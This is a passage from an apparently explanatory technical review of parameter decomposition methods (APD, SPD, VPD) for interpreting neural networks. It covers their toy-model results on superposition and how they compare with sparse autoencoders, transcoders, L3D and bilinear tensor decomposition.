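The total is now exactly W. The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide complicated computations. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues fix its importance at zero and let the adversary remove it. If the pentagon's five subcomponents were each 10 per cent too small, the remainder would be 0.1 W. Removing it would lower the output for feature 1 from 0.691 to 0.501, and training to reduce this error would push the subcomponents back towards their full size. A further loss directly penalises the remainder's squared size.

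VPD also predicts importance differently from SPD. A subcomponent can respond strongly to an activation and still have no effect on the output, because a later layer suppresses it. SPD's small networks take only this response as input. VPD uses one transformer that takes the activations entering every matrix, at every position in the text, and predicts all the importances together. This takes a lot of compute. Going by its stated dimensions, the transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

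### Mechanisms that merge without raising the rank

As the previous section noted, mechanisms that share a read or write direction can merge. With a shared read direction v, for example,

```
u₁ vᵀ + u₂ vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂) vᵀ
```

and the sum still has rank one. SPD's losses may not separate the two, because merging them leaves the total importance the same when only one is active, and lowers it when both are.

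This problem can occur even in the toy model, when it stores four features in two opposite pairs. If features 1 and 2 point along w and −w, their mechanisms add up to w (e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, which has rank one. This merged subcomponent gives a positive hidden value for feature 1 and a negative one for feature 2, and the ReLU sends each to the correct output. SPD's losses therefore do not favour the four mechanisms over two merged subcomponents. The merged subcomponents are also one possible SVD of the matrix, so in this case SPD could produce the same decomposition as SVD.

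Bushnaq and colleagues motivate their solution with the network from the previous section whose 64 rank-one circuits can merge into eight rank-one matrices. VPD discourages this by penalising subcomponents that are often important:

```
frequency loss = (1 / number of inputs) · sum over c of s_c log₂(1 + s_c)
```

Here s_c is the sum of g_cᵖ over all inputs in a batch. For a language model, each position in a text counts as one input. Suppose every circuit is active once in a batch of 64 inputs. If the circuits are separate, every s_c is 1 and the frequency loss is log₂ 2 = 1. If they are merged, eight subcomponents each have s_c = 8, and the frequency loss is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The importance loss is 1 in both cases, so only the frequency loss is lower when the circuits are separate. In a large batch, the difference between the two frequency losses is close to log₂ 8 = 3.

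Cutting a single mechanism in half would double this penalty, because both halves would be important on exactly the same inputs as the whole. Splitting lowers the penalty only if the parts can be important on different inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision needed to store a subcomponent. A small rounding error in the weights does damage on every input that uses them, so a frequently used subcomponent needs more digits to limit the total damage. Under some simplifying assumptions, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the frequency. They say they chose the formula mainly because it worked in experiments.

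VPD also lowers the exponent p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. Training is easier with a large p, but a small p brings the penalty closer to a count of subcomponents, since an importance of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 at p = 2 and 0.76 at p = 0.4.

### From rank-one pieces to larger mechanisms

A single mechanism can have rank greater than one, such as a matrix that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. SPD and VPD have to represent this matrix as u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ can be any two perpendicular unit vectors, so only the sum is meaningful, as with equal singular values. They also split a mechanism that involves several matrices, because each subcomponent belongs to one matrix. APD can represent such mechanisms directly, but SPD and VPD, which need less compute, require an extra step to group the subcomponents.

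Bushnaq and colleagues did this by hand in SPD, since they already knew the mechanisms of their toy models. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents automatically by returning to APD's idea of a shortest description:

```
cost = sum over groups of n · (log₂ K + α · rank)
```

K is the number of groups, n is the number of inputs on which at least one member of a group is important, and the rank is the number of subcomponents in that group. Suppose subcomponents A and B are important on the same 100 inputs, while C and D are each important on a separate set of 100 inputs.

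| Grouping | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 800 + 400α |
| A with B | 475 + 400α |
| C with D | 634 + 600α |

Joining A and B shortens the description for any α, because one name then covers both. Joining C and D also saves bits on names, but the method must then describe both whenever either is important, so joining them shortens the description only if α is below 0.83. Again, α determines how finely the method divides the network, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully.

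The grouping depends only on which subcomponents are important at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions. For example, an attention head compares a query from one word with a key from another, and the subcomponents that produce the query and key might never be important at the same word.

Grouping after training also makes the earlier test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, the test should only need to shrink them together, but the adversary can remove one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes significant problems in practice. They found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping and rarely used the groups in their analysis.

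### What the losses leave unproved

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to an SVD that returns more parts than the rank and chooses them by their effects later in the network. The comparison fits the form of the result, since both methods write a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. Braun and colleagues add that the read directions should follow the activations that reach the matrix, and the write directions should follow the gradients of the output. Directions that carry no activation or have no later effect would play no part in the decomposition. SVD of the weight matrix W alone uses neither activations nor gradients.

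Parameter decomposition lacks the general guarantees that SVD has. A matrix with distinct singular values has only one SVD, and standard algorithms compute it reliably. For parameter decomposition, a limited uniqueness result holds in the hand-made pentagon. If the masked output must match exactly for all masks, the unit-circle argument of the previous section implies that only the five columns reach the lowest possible total importance, which is 1 per input.

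The methods don't impose exact matching. They balance several losses, test a limited number of masks, and rely on training that may stop at a poor solution. Recovery also depends on the earlier assumption that mechanisms combine by addition, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. They see tentative support for it in existing theories of how networks compute in superposition, which satisfy it approximately. Even if the assumption holds, the losses might not be lowest at the true mechanisms, as the merged pairs show.

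Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. The same computation can have a higher total rank when the network spreads it over two layers, so APD may penalise it more. Bushnaq and colleagues note more broadly that their losses favour a short description of the weights in use, whereas the goal is a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. They say they have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

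Implementation details can matter as much as the criteria. SPD's formula for importance allowed slightly negative values, and therefore masks slightly below zero. Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing these negative masks for VPD eliminated much of the false splitting SPD had shown at high β₃. That splitting had looked like a consequence of penalising importance too heavily.

VPD also needs tuning, especially the weight on the importance loss. If the weight is too high, the output error becomes large, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a run mainly by its output error under a fresh adversary and by the number of important subcomponents per input. Neither number directly measures whether the subcomponents are the true mechanisms. Researchers can check that only in a network whose mechanisms they already know.

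## Do these methods recover the known mechanisms in toy models?

APD and SPD both recover the columns of W in the toy model of superposition, SPD almost exactly. Results are harder to judge for networks that compute more than a copy of their input, because researchers have disagreed about the right answer. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of trained network and one they wrote by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the three trained kinds and two harder variants. The table counts components for APD and rank-one subcomponents for SPD.

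| Network | Matrix | Largest possible rank | Expected | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | W, 2 × 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | W, 10 × 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The same two with a hidden identity matrix | I, 2 × 2 and 10 × 10 | 2 and 10 | 2 and 10 | failed | 2 and 10 |
| 100 functions, one layer | W_in, 50 × 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
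| 100 functions, one layer | W_out, 1,000 × 50 | 50 | unclear | 100 | 50, acting as one |
| 100 functions, two layers | each W_in, 25 × 1,000 | 25 | 100 | mostly one per function | 100 |
| 102 functions, three layers | each W_in, 17 × 1,000 | 17 | 102 | struggled | 102 |

### How closely the components match the columns

For the toy model of superposition, the right answer is the set of single-column matrices Z(c). Both groups of researchers measure the match with two scores. For each column of W, they look for the component whose own version of that column points most nearly the same way. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average of these best cosines. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) is the average length of the matching columns relative to the columns of W:

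```
MMCS = average over j of the largest cosine, over all c,
       between column j of P_c and column j of W
ML2R = average over j of
       length of column j of the best P_c / length of column j of W
```

Perfect recovery gives 1 on both.

| Network | Method | MMCS | ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 in 2 | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 in 10 | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
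| 5 in 2, hidden identity | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, hidden identity | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's columns point in nearly the right directions (a cosine of 0.996 is an angle of about 5 degrees), but they are 7 to 11 per cent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect a conflict between two of the losses. The simplicity loss grows with a component's singular values, so shorter columns reduce it. With p = 0.5, cutting a column from length 1 to 0.893 lowers its penalty from 1 to 0.945. The components still add up to W, so the missing part of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues think the minimality loss encourages this, because each component includes a little of the other mechanisms to reproduce the interference in the network's output. SPD avoids this conflict because it has no simplicity loss.

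APD was also brittle on the smaller network. Braun and colleagues got the result for five features only by computing the attributions from the network made of APD's components instead of from the original. This change did not help in other settings. They blame the heavy interference in a two-dimensional hidden space, and they had less trouble with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD gave the same result from different random starting points, with less tuning.

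### How SVD would score

Neither group's table of scores has a row for SVD or NMF, but we can calculate SVD's scores on the hand-made pentagon. Column 1 lies along the horizontal axis, so the horizontal component matches it with a cosine of 1. The vertical component matches columns 2 and 5 with a cosine of 0.951, and the horizontal component matches columns 3 and 4 with a cosine of 0.809. The MMCS is the mean of these five cosines, 0.904. The ML2R is also 0.904, because the share of each column's length that its matching component contains is equal to the cosine.

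SVD would do slightly better than APD on length, although it recovers at most one of the five mechanisms. In two dimensions, some axis is always fairly close to any given column, so a score of 0.9 is weak evidence that a method has found the mechanisms. The network with 40 features is a better test. If SVD's ten axes have no special relation to the 40 columns, its MMCS should be around 0.6, compared with 0.996 for APD and 1.000 for SPD. For ordinary NMF, the MMCS on the pentagon is undefined. Both entries of column 4 are negative, so NMF fits the column with zeros, and a zero vector has no direction.

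Another weakness is that neither score measures whether a component is zero in columns other than the one it matches. A method that returned all of W as a single component would match every column perfectly and get 1 on both scores. The mixed split from the section on non-uniqueness, in which every component reads all five features, would also get a perfect MMCS, though its ML2R would be only 0.6. The evidence for recovery therefore also depends on the plots of individual components, each of which shows one column of the pentagon.

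### A matrix that needs no extra components

A method that can exceed the rank might do so when it shouldn't. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix into the hidden layer:

```
output = ReLU(WᵀI W x + b)
```

The identity matrix I passes the hidden vector on unchanged, so it is a single mechanism of rank m1, like the copying matrix in the previous section. The correct decomposition for the pentagon therefore has five subcomponents for W and two for I.

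SPD found these seven and left the rest near zero. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, it found 40 for W and 10 for I. APD did not recover the mechanisms of these networks.

The result matters because sparse dictionary learning often behaves differently. Given a larger dictionary, it tends to return more features, each narrower, which researchers call feature splitting. A layer that only copies its input could end up with a separate direction for every kind of input.

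Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition avoids this because extra subcomponents would stop the sum from matching the weights. That can't be the whole reason, since the identity matrix also has an exact split into five parts, one for each feature:

```
I = 0.4 (w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ + w₄w₄ᵀ + w₅w₅ᵀ)
```

This follows from the earlier result that W Wᵀ is 2.5 times the identity. The split fails on minimality because the five directions overlap, so all five parts respond when feature 1 is on. Removing any one of them lowers the output for feature 1 from 0.691 to between 0.291 and 0.653. Reproducing the output exactly therefore takes all five parts whenever feature 1 is on. A split along two perpendicular axes never takes more than two, so its importance loss is lower.

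### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

The toy model of superposition stores features but computes nothing new from them. Braun and colleagues designed another network, the toy model of compressed computation, to test whether APD could separate computations that share neurons. The network has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each non-zero 1 per cent of the time. For each input x_i, the correct output is x_i + ReLU(x_i).

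A fixed random matrix W_E maps the inputs to a vector with 1,000 coordinates. A layer of 50 neurons multiplies this vector by the matrix W_in, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the matrix W_out. The network adds the layer's output to the 1,000-coordinate vector, then multiplies the sum by the transpose of W_E to get 100 outputs. The addition, called a residual connection, supplies the x_i part of the answer, so the layer has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

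The trained network handles all 100 inputs about equally well, but not very accurately. When one input is at full strength, the network outputs about 1.6 instead of 2. Each function uses several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions. Braun and colleagues therefore expected 100 mechanisms, but the rank of W_in is at most 50.

They gave APD 130 components for the 100 functions, because some components tend to stop responding to any input during training. To compare the result with the original network, they calculated how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying the weight from the input to the neuron by the weight from the neuron to the matching output. For each function, APD had a component that used the same neurons as the original network, again with some shrinkage.

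Braun and colleagues also removed half of the components at random. The output changed only slightly if they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but the error was large if they removed those too. On some inputs, however, the error rose even when they kept the supposedly responsible components, because some components partly implemented a second function.

SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. When only one input was active, at 0.75, only that input's subcomponent had high importance. SPD's neuron contributions matched the original model's more closely than APD's did, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not see components performing part of a second function.

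However, this run gave SPD only 100 subcomponents per matrix. It therefore shows that SPD can go well past the rank of 50 and assign one subcomponent to each function, but not that SPD would have stopped at 100 if more had been available. The deeper networks described below are better evidence on that point, since SPD had several times as many subcomponents as it needed.

### A correction to the known answer

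The two methods give different results for W_out. APD divided it into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were important at once when only one input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the 50 form a single mechanism of rank 50, which writes the whole layer's result back into the main vector. They now think the APD result was wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of k, the number of components that APD may use per input.

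The identity matrix suggests why one large mechanism is plausible. Each function produces a pattern of activity over the 50 neurons, and 100 patterns in 50 dimensions must overlap, so a subcomponent that reads one pattern will also respond to others. The ReLU after W_in can remove these unwanted responses, but there is no ReLU after W_out, so unwanted responses there go straight into the output. Splitting W_out more finely would then require more subcomponents for each input.

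Bushnaq and colleagues also note that SPD reproduces the original computation more cleanly, and that its result fits then-unpublished theoretical predictions. But the number of subcomponents depends on the settings here too. With too strong an importance loss, SPD also divided W_out into about 100 parts, though its output error was large.

This correction shows that "ground truth" can mean different things in different toy models. One can work out the pentagon's mechanisms from the network's formula before running any method. For W_out, Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether to expect 100 mechanisms or one. The earlier answer came from APD's result and the later one from SPD's, so SPD's agreement with the later answer does not count as recovery of a known mechanism. A fair test would need an argument for the right answer that doesn't depend on the method being tested.

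SVD's rank limit also does no harm for W_out. If W_out is one mechanism of rank 50, SVD's 50 components add up to it, just as SPD's do. The same applies to the hidden identity matrix. SPD has the advantage in W and W_in, which have more mechanisms than their rank.

### Mechanisms spread over several layers

On the two-layer version of this network, APD was given 200 components. It again found components that each matched a single function, using neurons in both layers, but more components combined two functions than in the one-layer network. Forcing each component to have rank one in each layer fixed most of this mixing, and SPD later built in a similar constraint.

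In the two-layer network, SPD had 400 subcomponents available per matrix and used 100 in each of the two input matrices, four times the largest possible rank. In a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons in total, it had 500 available per matrix and used 102 in each input matrix, six times the largest possible rank. In each network, the output matrices from all the layers together formed one mechanism, with rank 50 in the two-layer network and 51 in the three-layer one.

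These results were less stable than those for the pentagon and varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the neuron contributions were also systematically a little too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why.

APD worked less well on the network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. This network adds up four wave-shaped functions, each with its own switch and ten neurons spread over two layers. No two functions share a neuron, so separating them should be easier than in the trained networks. Even the best example, which Braun and colleagues say they picked from many runs, had some weights in the wrong component.

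### Does the network compute a hundred functions at all?

Computation in superposition means relying on sparse inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the compressed-computation model probably doesn't do this.

With 50 neurons, the simplest strategy is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has no error when its input is negative, because the correct ReLU value is then zero. When the input is positive, the average squared error is 1/3. The average error is therefore 1/6 for each ignored function, and 1/12, or about 0.083, across all 100 functions. The trained network reaches about 0.06, according to the 2025 post of the same title, so it seemed to be using a more sophisticated strategy.

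Bhagat and colleagues trace the advantage to the residual connection. The random directions in W_E are not quite at right angles, so the path around the layer doesn't return x exactly. It also mixes a little of every other input into each output. To give the right answer, the layer has to correct this as well as compute the ReLU functions:

```
layer's target = ReLU(x) + M x      where M = I − W_EᵀW_E
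```

The entries of M are typically about 0.03 because that is the usual size of the dot product between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target and got the same behaviour as in the original. They could then vary M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. As they increased M from zero, the loss fell until the entries reached about 0.03, then rose again.

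M might still have served only to help the network find a good way to compute all 100 functions during training. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M, then continued training it without M. The loss immediately returned to the level of the simple strategy or above. They also found that the neurons mostly read and write in the 50-dimensional space where M has positive eigenvalues, meaning it scales vectors without reversing them. Fifty neurons can't span more than 50 dimensions, but the fact that they mostly use these particular 50 suggests that M shaped the solution.

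Bhagat and colleagues applied SVD and semi-NMF to M and matrices derived from it. They did not use these methods to split the trained weights, so their experiment is not the missing baseline for APD and SPD. Weights that they built from a semi-NMF of M performed better than the simple strategy but did not match the trained network.

Braun and colleagues chose the name "compressed computation" for this model because they already suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the objection in a footnote and do not dispute it.

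Despite this objection, SPD did split W_in, whose rank is at most 50, into 100 subcomponents that the network uses on different inputs. But the objection weakens the claim that each subcomponent computes one of 100 functions, and therefore the claim that anyone knows the correct decomposition of this network.

### A replacement test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed the network so that it probably does compute all 100 functions. They removed the residual connection, and M with it, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. A post of the same title credits the idea of using the fourth power to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq. The fourth power discourages solutions that leave some functions uncomputed, because it gives large errors more weight. One error of 1 and four errors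 of 0.5 have the same total when squared, but when raised to the fourth power, the single error is four times the total of the other four.

The new network still learned only half of the functions with squared error, but with the fourth power of the error it learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than the simple strategy's. Other exponents above 2 also worked.

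Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out most of how it does this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The output matrix detects which set is active. To test this, they moved the activity produced by one input to another input's neurons, for every pair of inputs with sets of equal size. The strongest output was always the one belonging to the new set. A simplified network with only three adjustable numbers, plus the list of sets, had a loss 13 per cent higher than the trained one. They cannot fully explain the remaining differences in the weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, an outside study from 2026, accepts that this network computes in superposition.

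Researchers have an account of this network's mechanism that did not come from APD or SPD. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test both methods on the network but have not yet reported results. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a network's real computation from interference in a case where the interference is known.

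## Which other decompositions get past the limit?

Several methods besides parameter decomposition can return more components than the rank of the matrix, but most of them decompose something other than the weight matrix.

| Method | What it splits | Why there can be more parts than dimensions | What selects one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activation vectors | the directions can overlap | few directions per vector |
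| Transcoder | what a layer does to its input | the substitute layer can have any width | few active units per input |
| Local Loss Landscape Decomposition | gradients with respect to the weights | parameter space has one dimension per weight | few directions per gradient |
| Tensor decomposition | the weights of a bilinear layer, as a three-index table | a third index allows longer unique sums | the table itself, under certain conditions |
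| Sparse weight factorisation | a weight matrix | the two factors can share any number of units | few non-zero entries |

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activation vectors from one point in a model. For an activation vector h, it computes

```
z = σ(E h + b)
ĥ = D z + c
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (penalty on z)
```

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that sets many entries of z to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, usually called features, and z holds their strengths. The penalty keeps z sparse, but TopK versions can omit it because they keep only the k largest entries of z.

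This is a form of sparse dictionary learning that can be trained gradually. The directions don't have to be at right angles, so D can have any number of columns. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 16,384 directions for GPT-2 activations, which have 768 coordinates.

For the hand-made pentagon, we can write down a sparse autoencoder directly:

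```
z = ReLU((Wᵀh − 0.309) / 0.691)
ĥ = W z
```

When feature 1 is on at full strength, h is w₁, so z is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ĥ is w₁ again. The same holds for the other four features. The dictionary therefore contains all five write directions, although the hidden space has only two dimensions.

But the autoencoder doesn't split W, because it finds only the matrix's output directions and not its input directions. Suppose an earlier layer sent the five features along a different set of perpendicular directions q₁ to q₅, and the weight matrix were w₁q₁ᵀ + … + w₅q₅ᵀ. The weights and their mechanisms would be different, but the hidden vectors would be the same as before, and so would the autoencoder.

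### Which features reappear

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries give conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, but trained autoencoders may not meet those conditions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), as cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting point, to see which features reappear. They counted a feature as present in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

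Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable features also responded more often than the stable ones to surface patterns such as word fragments. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent. Older autoencoders that use a penalty instead of TopK had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less well at similar sparsity.

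The unstable features differed from run to run, but they spanned similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They made 80 features in general directions and 20 more that lay in one plane, and each data vector was the sum of eight of the 100 features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but each of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

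If eight features are drawn at random, about half of the data vectors contain two or more that lie in the plane, and different combinations can then give the same vector, as with the pentagon. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

Checking that features are easy to interpret can't replace checking that they reappear. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced few stable features, but automatic interpretation could still give their features high scores.

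### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is different. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

```
loss = ‖MLP(x) − (D σ(E x + b) + c)‖² + α · (penalty on active units)
```

A transcoder is a substitute for a layer, with its own weights and usually many more units, only a few of which are active on any input. Unlike an autoencoder, it maps the layer's input to its output. But the layer itself could compute the same outputs in a different way.

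Suppose a layer adds two whole numbers from 0 to 9. A transcoder with 100 units, one for each pair of numbers, reproduces every answer with a single active unit. It is accurate and very sparse, but it is a lookup table, so it doesn't show how the layer adds. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) warns that a decomposition can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be a different algorithm from the original.

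### How transcoders compare with VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on their four-layer language model. A per-layer transcoder replaces a single MLP layer, while each unit of a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and writes to several. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the next-word prediction loss rose above the original model's 2.71.

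VPD did better than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective. Its loss rose less for the same number of active parts, whether the count was per matrix, per MLP layer or by total number of parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to match the output of each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is arguably unfair to the transcoders, so they also trained transcoders on the final output.

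VPD's overall advantage then disappeared. The results depended on whether each replacement layer received the original model's activations or those produced by earlier replacements, including the errors those replacements introduced. The table gives the increase in loss.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
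| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders could beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the other conditions. A faithful copy of each layer would work under both. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that transcoders trained with errors passed on from earlier transcoders had learned to correct those errors as well as imitate the layer.

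VPD's stability counts in its favour, but it is partly a result of training with random and adversarial masks. These masks expose VPD to many kinds of partial replacement, including ones similar to both tests. Transcoders trained separately for each layer were less fragile, raising the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when used one at a time and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared interpretability by asking a language model to pick out the one text that didn't activate a given part. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final output. To get this result, they ignored causal importances below 0.1, which they considered noise.

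### More capacity and different starting points

To test VPD for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues increased its capacity eightfold, from about 19,000 subcomponents to about 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of units in use grew roughly in proportion to capacity.

They then looked for direct signs of splitting by counting how many units in a smaller version had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. The share was 57.0 per cent for per-layer transcoders with dictionary sizes of about 4,000 and 32,000, and 2.7 per cent for VPD's smallest and largest runs.

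The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD subcomponents often have no close match, so few can have two. Between VPD runs that differed only in their starting point, the average best cosine for write directions was 0.48, below the cutoff for a match. The constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD does not split features.

The comparison between starting points gives the following average best cosines:

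| Method | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |

VPD's rank-one matrices are far more alike across runs after training than at the start, when their similarity was 0.01, but each run still produces a somewhat different set. Transcoders trained layer by layer are much more consistent, though this doesn't make them faithful, since two runs could learn the same lookup table. VPD's low similarity still counts against treating the subcomponents from any one run as the network's only mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are unsure how much weight to give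 these figures, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

### Decomposing gradients

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) also wanted to get from activations to the mechanisms that produce them. Their method, L3D, looks for directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks. L3D decomposes gradients, whereas APD and SPD decompose the weights, as Christensen and Smith (2025) also note in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

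For each input x, L3D picks another input at random and uses the model's output on it as a reference. It then calculates how changing each weight would move the output for x towards or away from that reference:

```
g = gradient of D(f(x), reference) with respect to the weights
s = V_in g
ĝ = V_out (s, with all but the largest entries set to zero)
loss = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖
```

D measures the difference between two outputs, and in the toy models it is a form of squared error. V_in turns the gradient into one number per subnetwork. L3D keeps the largest 10 per cent of these numbers across a batch, and V_out turns them back into an approximate gradient. Training adjusts V_in and V_out to reduce the loss. The columns of V_out are the subnetworks, and L3D stores them in low-rank form to save memory.

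The pentagon shows why gradients can reveal mechanisms. Treat W and Wᵀ as two separate matrices, and switch on feature 1. Only the first output is above zero, so only changes to that output matter. If feature 1 is off in the reference, the gradient of the squared error is

```
1.382 Z(1)    for the first matrix
1.382 Z(1)ᵀ   for the second
```

A different reference can change only the gradient's scalar factor. When only one feature is active, the gradients therefore all lie along a single line in parameter space, which is the direction of that feature's mechanism. The five mechanisms share no weights, so their lines are at right angles to each other. A sparse dictionary of gradients can find all five, even though W has rank two.

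When features 1 and 3 are both on, the network wrongly outputs feature 2, and the gradient describes how to change that output. Only about 12 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies in the space spanned by the five mechanisms, so L3D can't reconstruct such gradients well even when it has the correct mechanisms.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy models.

| Toy model | Subnetworks allowed | Reconstruction error | Result |
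|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 5 features through 2 dimensions | 5, rank 1 | 19% | one per feature |
| Computes weighted sums of 10 features through 5 dimensions | 10, rank 1 | 6.4% | one per input feature |
| The same task with 30 features that are active in groups of five | 8, rank 3 | not stated | one per group, two unused |
| Squares 5 numbers using four layers of 10 neurons | 5, rank 2 | 32% | one per number |

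In the first model, the subnetworks' read and write directions were almost parallel to the original ones. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19 per cent error to interference between features, which fits the calculation above. In the second model, the subnetworks share weights, so their directions overlap in parameter space. The weighted sums that the researchers calculated from them still closely matched the ones they had built into the task (r² = 0.92).

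In the first two results, L3D found more subnetworks than the rank, but it was given exactly the right number. The third result better tests whether L3D can find the number itself, since it had eight subnetworks available and used six. For the squaring network, Chrisman and colleagues also tried 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks of rank one. Each subnetwork in use still handled a single number, though runs with more subnetworks left more of them unused. They think the high error of the five-subnetwork run came mostly from the 10 per cent setting, which allows fewer than one subnetwork per input on average.

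L3D's subnetworks do not have to add up to the weights, unlike the components in APD or SPD. Their lengths and signs are arbitrary, so L3D gives the directions of mechanisms but does not decompose W. For the pentagon, the five directions can be rescaled to sum to W, but in general there may be no such rescaling.

L3D also relies on the gradient at the network's current weights to predict the effects of larger changes. In the toy networks, moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs for inputs that used it, and in the squaring network this held even for fairly large changes. Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. They found many readable subnetworks, but the reconstruction error was 40 per cent, and they describe the result as primarily qualitative.

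### Bilinear layers as three-index tables

Kruskal's theorem gives unique sums with more terms than dimensions, but it needs a third index, which an ordinary weight matrix doesn't have. A bilinear layer has one. It applies two matrices L and R to the same input, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix D. Output k is

```
output_k = sum over h of D_kh (l_h · x)(r_h · x)
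         = sum over i and j of B_kij x_i x_j

B_kij = sum over h of D_kh L_hi R_hj
```

where h runs over the hidden units, and l_h and r_h are row h of L and R. The entry B_kij determines how much the product of inputs i and j adds to output k. The table B describes everything the layer does, with no nonlinear function left over. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, report that bilinear layers do almost as well in language models as the gated layers in common use. But researchers have to train a network with bilinear layers to use this analysis, since the gated layers include another nonlinear function.

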